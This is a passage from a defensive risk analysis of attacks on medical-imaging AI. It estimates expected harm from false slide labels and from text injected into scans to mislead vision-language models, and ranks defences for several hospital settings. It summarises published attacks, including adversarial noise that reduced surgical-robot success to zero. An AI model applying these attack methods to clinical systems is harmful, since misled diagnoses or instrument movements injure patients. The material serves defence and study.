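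These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Industry groups had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but the final compromise rejected this, so both sets of rules will apply.

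Team-NB represents notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices in Europe. In *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, it says manufacturers should still face only one combined assessment. It also warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act and that the extra year may be too short to arrange it.

The duties could also become narrower before 2028. An introductory recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) supports letting the European Commission limit specific AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 might exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

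A hospital buying a system now cannot assume that regulatory approval in Europe or the United States included a test with false labels. It can make the test a condition of purchase and specify the versions of each image, the text heights at the model's input, the number of patients and the highest acceptable failure rate in each direction.

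## Ranking the defences for a given hospital system

A hospital that cannot install every defence at once should start with those that prevent the most harm for their cost. For each cause of error, such as false labels or malicious text, it can estimate

expected harm = images × share exposed × share misled × share uncaught × severity

The share exposed is the fraction of images that carry the misleading input. The share misled is the fraction of those images on which the input causes the model to give a wrong answer. The share uncaught is the fraction of those wrong answers that nobody corrects before they affect a patient. Severity is a weight that clinicians choose, for example 1 for a needless repeat scan and 10 for a missed cancer. The value of a defence is the harm it prevents minus any harm it causes, such as new errors on clean images.

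### Which terms have data

| Term | Evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The hospital's own records | Very little |
| Share exposed, ordinary labels | Surveys of pen marks on slides | How many labels are false |
| Share exposed, attacks | None from clinical systems | The whole figure |
| Share misled | Laboratory experiments, mostly on general-purpose models | The rate for the hospital's product, until someone tests it |
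| Share uncaught | Experiments with radiologists | The rate in pathology and in routine work |
| Severity | Clinical judgement | The exact weights |

Estimates of the share of AI errors that radiologists fail to catch vary widely. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of cancers without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography experiment with 2,760 decisions, found that radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. The least experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time after a wrong suggestion. A reasonable guess is therefore 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20%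 to 80%.

### A worked example with 100,000 slides

Suppose a pathology department runs a VLM on 100,000 slides a year. The first two shares in the table come from the German survey by Clusmann and colleagues, and the other three are guesses.

| Step | Share | Slides remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Slide has pen marks | 18.1% | 18,100 |
| Marks include readable text | 66.6% | about 12,050 |
| Text is diagnostically false | 1% (guess) | about 121 |
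| Model follows the text | 95% (guess) | about 115 |
| Nobody catches the error | 50% (guess) | about 57 |

The 95% figure is close to the experimental result, since none of the three models answered correctly when a handwritten label was false. No data supports the 1% figure.

An attacker could cause the same number of errors with about 200 images a year, or roughly four a week. This assumes the same checking by staff and a success rate of 0.57, the median Akbasli and colleagues found for text that reviewers could not see (200 × 0.57 × 0.5 = 57). The rate comes from brain MRI, so applying it to pathology is another guess.

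If staff catch the same share of both kinds of error, that share cancels out. The break-even number of malicious images is then

N = 12,050 × f × 0.95 / 0.57 ≈ 20,100 × f

where f is the fraction of readable text that is false. If the share uncaught were 20% or 80% instead of 50%, false labels would cause 23 or 92 errors a year, but the break-even number would still be about 200. Other changes do move it.

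| Assumption changed | Errors from false labels | Malicious images that would match them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 200 |
| 0.1% of readable text is false | 6 | 20 |
| 5% of readable text is false | 286 | 1,005 |
| The attacker uses visible text (success rate 0.97) | 57 | 118 |
| Protective prompts reduce attack success to 0.44 | 57 | 260 |
| Staff catch only a fifth of malicious errors | 57 | 126 |
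| Each malicious error is five times as severe | 57 | 40 |

The fraction of false text matters most, and a hospital can measure it. If a pathologist compared 300 readable labels with the final diagnoses and found three false ones, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. That range corresponds to about 12 to 165 uncaught errors a year.

The defences can change order at a different point from the threats, because one defence may work against more than one threat. Suppose masking stops 80% of false labels and half of malicious text, while network controls stop 80% of malicious images and no false labels. Masking then prevents more errors until there are about 540 malicious images a year, even though the threats change order at 200.

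This comparison does not account for the correct labels that masking also removes. Masking makes sense only when the model reads tissue well and the department wants an independent check.

### A fixed-function classifier inside the PACS

This software has no prompt to protect, so the main concerns are altered files and misleading marks.

1. Keep imaging servers off the open internet, encrypt transfers and limit who can write to the PACS. These controls protect patient records too, and they guard against rewritten scans as well as pixel noise.
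2. Test the product on marked and unmarked images at the threshold it will use. Ink and scale bars have caused large errors without an attacker, and the test is cheap.
3. Make sure a radiologist reads every scan that the software calls normal. This reduces the share uncaught, whatever caused the error.
4. Require digital signatures from scanners that can produce them. This ranks lower because many older scanners can't.
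5. Consider adversarial training last. An intruder who can write to the PACS can rewrite the anatomy instead, which also deceives the radiologist.

AI-generated alterations are a further reason to protect the file before hardening the model. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that defences designed around pixel noise may be inadequate against them, and that testing only with conventional gradient attacks may underestimate the risk. Adversarial training should rank higher if the software acts without a human reader or if someone has stolen the model's weights.

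### A VLM that drafts reports on outside scans

Here the hospital does not control what happens to an image before it arrives, and the model takes in text from several places. Suppose the hospital imports 10,000 scans a year and one in 500 has another patient's report attached. In Lee and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, false text reversed between 46% and 78% of correct readings on average, depending on the type of text. At those rates, if staff catch half the errors, five to eight a year remain. With the same checks, only 16 to 27 malicious scans with a success rate of 0.57 would cause as many errors, so both mismatched reports and malicious scans need attention early.

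1. Match every report and letter to the right patient and date, and send the model only the text it needs. Mix-ups happen without an attacker, and software can do much of the checking.
2. Mask unexpected text in the copy of the image that goes to the model. This works even if someone added the text before the scan reached the hospital.
3. Ask radiologists to record their own finding before they see the draft, at least for a random sample of scans. This can catch errors of any origin, but it takes time.
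4. Ask outside clinics to send scans over an encrypted connection instead of on disc, and compare suspicious files with the clinic's copy. Encryption cannot help if someone altered the file at the clinic.
5. Leave defences against pixel noise until last, because typing a false diagnosis takes less skill and gives the attacker more control over the report.

A protective prompt costs almost nothing to add, but the test results are too weak for it to replace any of these measures.

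### A skin app for patients

No clinician checks the app's result, so close to 100% of wrong results could go uncaught. The user takes the photograph, so hospital network controls offer little protection. Users who deliberately fool the app mostly harm themselves, unless an insurer or clinic acts on the result. Honest mistakes with ink, rulers and poor focus therefore matter more than deliberate deception.

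1. Don't let the app tell users that a lesion is harmless. It can advise an urgent appointment, but a low score should not discourage someone from seeing a doctor.
2. Detect writing, rulers and blur, then ask for another photograph. A retake costs the user a few seconds and exposes nobody to radiation.
3. Keep the model on a server, limit repeated submissions and return no numerical scores. This makes it harder to search for an image that produces a chosen answer.
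4. Use adversarial training if the model runs on the phone. The third measure then offers little protection, because an attacker can extract the model and compute noise with full access to it.

If the app contains a VLM, the second measure also guards against misleading words on a plaster or sleeve. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* describes this kind of attack outside medicine.

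### Live surgical video

Smoke from surgical instruments can reduce a model's accuracy as much as an attack can. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*, Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) added simulated faults to recordings of gallbladder operations and asked models to identify the stage of surgery. These models match video to captions, as contrastive encoders do with images. They also made RobustEndoCLIP by tuning one layer of SurgVLP on 16% of the clean training data.

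| Model | Clean | Smoke | Motion blur | Lost data packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurgVLP | 40.2% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| HecVLP | 44.4% | 7.3% | 12.8% | 17.4% |
| PeskaVLP | 39.2% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| RobustEndoCLIP | 47.1% | 38.9% | 16.8% | 46.3% |

The faults were severe, and the test used only five long clips. Tuning didn't help everywhere. On a collection of digestive-tract images with smoke, RobustEndoCLIP scored 11.4%, about the same as the other models.

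If smoke like this filled 5% of clips and lowered accuracy from 40% to 7%, it would add about 1.7 errors per 100 clips. False text throughout a clip lowered accuracy by 30 to 54 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' surgical experiment. An attacker would therefore have to alter roughly 3% to 6% of clips to cause as many errors. The 5% is a guess, and the two experiments used different models and tasks.

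Pixel noise matters more when a model controls instruments. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 620 trials in which a surgical robot removed foam fragments from artificial tissue or stitched the tissue. When they used knowledge of the robot's model to alter its video, success rates fell by an average of 61%. In the foam task, noise computed for each frame cut all three models' success rates from 70–90% to zero, while random noise had little effect.

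Computing that noise took three to five seconds per frame for two of the models, which is too slow for live video. A separately trained network produced disguised changes in brightness and contrast within 8 milliseconds, and these also reduced success to zero. Each combination had only ten trials, and such models are not yet in clinical use.

For a model that only advises the surgeon, a sensible order is:

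1. Train and test it on smoke, blur and lost data, and make the software withhold its answer when the picture is poor. These faults occur in ordinary operations.
2. Isolate the link between the endoscope and the computer, and authenticate the video. An intruder on this link can keep false text on screen for a whole operation.
3. Take the video before other equipment adds its readouts, where possible, and mask any remaining text.
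4. Show the model's output as advice and record false alarms. A surgeon has little time to check each message and may start to ignore them.
5. Add defences against pixel noise. If the model moves instruments, this should rise to second place, alongside protection of the link, because a wrong movement can injure the patient before anyone reacts.

### The dispute over priorities

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue for putting ordinary security first because altering a medical record is much easier than altering an image to deceive a model, and can achieve the same result. They also cite a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Raff works for CrowdStrike, which sells conventional security products, but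 the argument does not depend on his employer.

They express the trade-off as a break-even rule. If a normal model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks and all errors are equally serious, a robust model is worthwhile only if its loss of accuracy is below A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. With 200 attacks per 100,000 images, it could lose only 0.19 percentage points, or about 1.9 points if an error caused by an attack were ten times as serious as other errors. The rule favours robustness because it assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds and every attack on the robust model fails. It also leaves out the computation needed for robust training, which the researchers say can be 100 to 1,000 times as much as for normal training.

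*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a related case from computer security. A later paper on network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), cites it as finding no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to evade detection. Hospitals may differ, and a successful attack might go unnoticed. Ordinary security also does not stop a pathologist from writing the wrong stage on a slide.

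Researchers who study pixel noise focus on the worst case. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) points out that altered images can pass a manual check because they look like the originals. Ma and colleagues, who had full access to the models, reduced some medical classifiers to below 1% accuracy with changes of less than one grey step. A model that could withstand every change of up to 16 grey steps would also withstand faint text within that limit.

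The tests of adversarial training and filtering showed that current defences do not offer that guarantee, and even a perfect guarantee would not cover large lettering or a false report. The worst-case argument is strongest for surgical robots and for software that attackers can reverse-engineer.

Those who would defend against embedded text first emphasise how little skill text attacks take. Clusmann and colleagues, for example, needed no access to the models' internals. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) reports that text misled large non-medical VLMs more effectively than gradient attacks, with little computing power. Akbasli and colleagues call for software that treats text in images as untrusted, records of where each input came from, and mandatory human verification before clinical use. Starting with text is best for most VLMs, since the same measures also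 reduce harm from honest mistakes. It helps much less with a classifier that cannot read.

The remaining position is that hospitals should not use VLMs for diagnosis yet. According to heise online, the pen-mark researchers concluded that commercial models often lack the accuracy needed for clinical use. The slide example supports this conclusion. A model that is wrong on 48% of unlabelled slides, the average for tumour stage in that study, would make 48,000 errors in 100,000 slides, and 24,000 would remain if staff caught half. False labels would add only 57. The two sources would cause similar numbers of errors only if the model's error rate on unlabelled slides were about 0.1%.

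This is a convincing reason to keep the general-purpose models in that study out of diagnosis. It doesn't settle the question for specialised products, which may be much more accurate. A ban also needs enforcement, because staff could still paste images into public chatbots.

### Whether unknown attack rates make the ranking arbitrary

The slide example only requires a judgement about whether attacks are likely to exceed a break-even number. If the ranking needed an exact attack rate, users could choose one that gave the order they wanted, because nobody knows how many medical images attackers alter.

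A hospital's security staff may find it easier to judge the chance of a break-in than to guess the annual number of attacks. If malware altered 2,000 slides before anyone discovered it, a 10% chance of such an incident each year would give an expected 200 malicious images a year. Staff can then discuss whether 10% is too high. However, 2,000 altered slides in one year could overwhelm a department that would cope with 200 a year, and the average doesn't show this.

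Raff and colleagues also recommend random audits to estimate an upper bound on the attack rate. If a hospital checked 1,500 randomly chosen images and found no tampering, the 95% upper bound would be 0.2%. Auditors would have to compare each file with an original copy, since a second reader could miss faint text or a rewritten scan. An audit is also weak evidence about future break-ins.

The FDA advises judging how easily someone could exploit a flaw, which doesn't require an attack rate. A summary of FDA guidance by the consultancy RegDesk pairs this with how severely the flaw could harm a patient. A hospital could therefore apply the formula to labels and smoke, and rank attacks in a separate list by ease of exploitation and severity of harm. It would still have to divide one budget between the two lists, and break-even numbers help with that.

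Encrypting image transfers protects patient records, and matching reports to patients prevents honest mix-ups, so both are worthwhile even if nobody attacks the model. The case for adversarial training depends more on the attack rate, because its only clear benefit is against deliberate noise. In the slide example, losing 0.5 percentage points of accuracy would be acceptable if attackers altered 1% of images but not if they altered 0.2%, and no hospital has the data to tell those rates apart in advance. Severity weights can also be manipulated, so clinicians should agree on them before anyone calculates which product or defence ranks highest.
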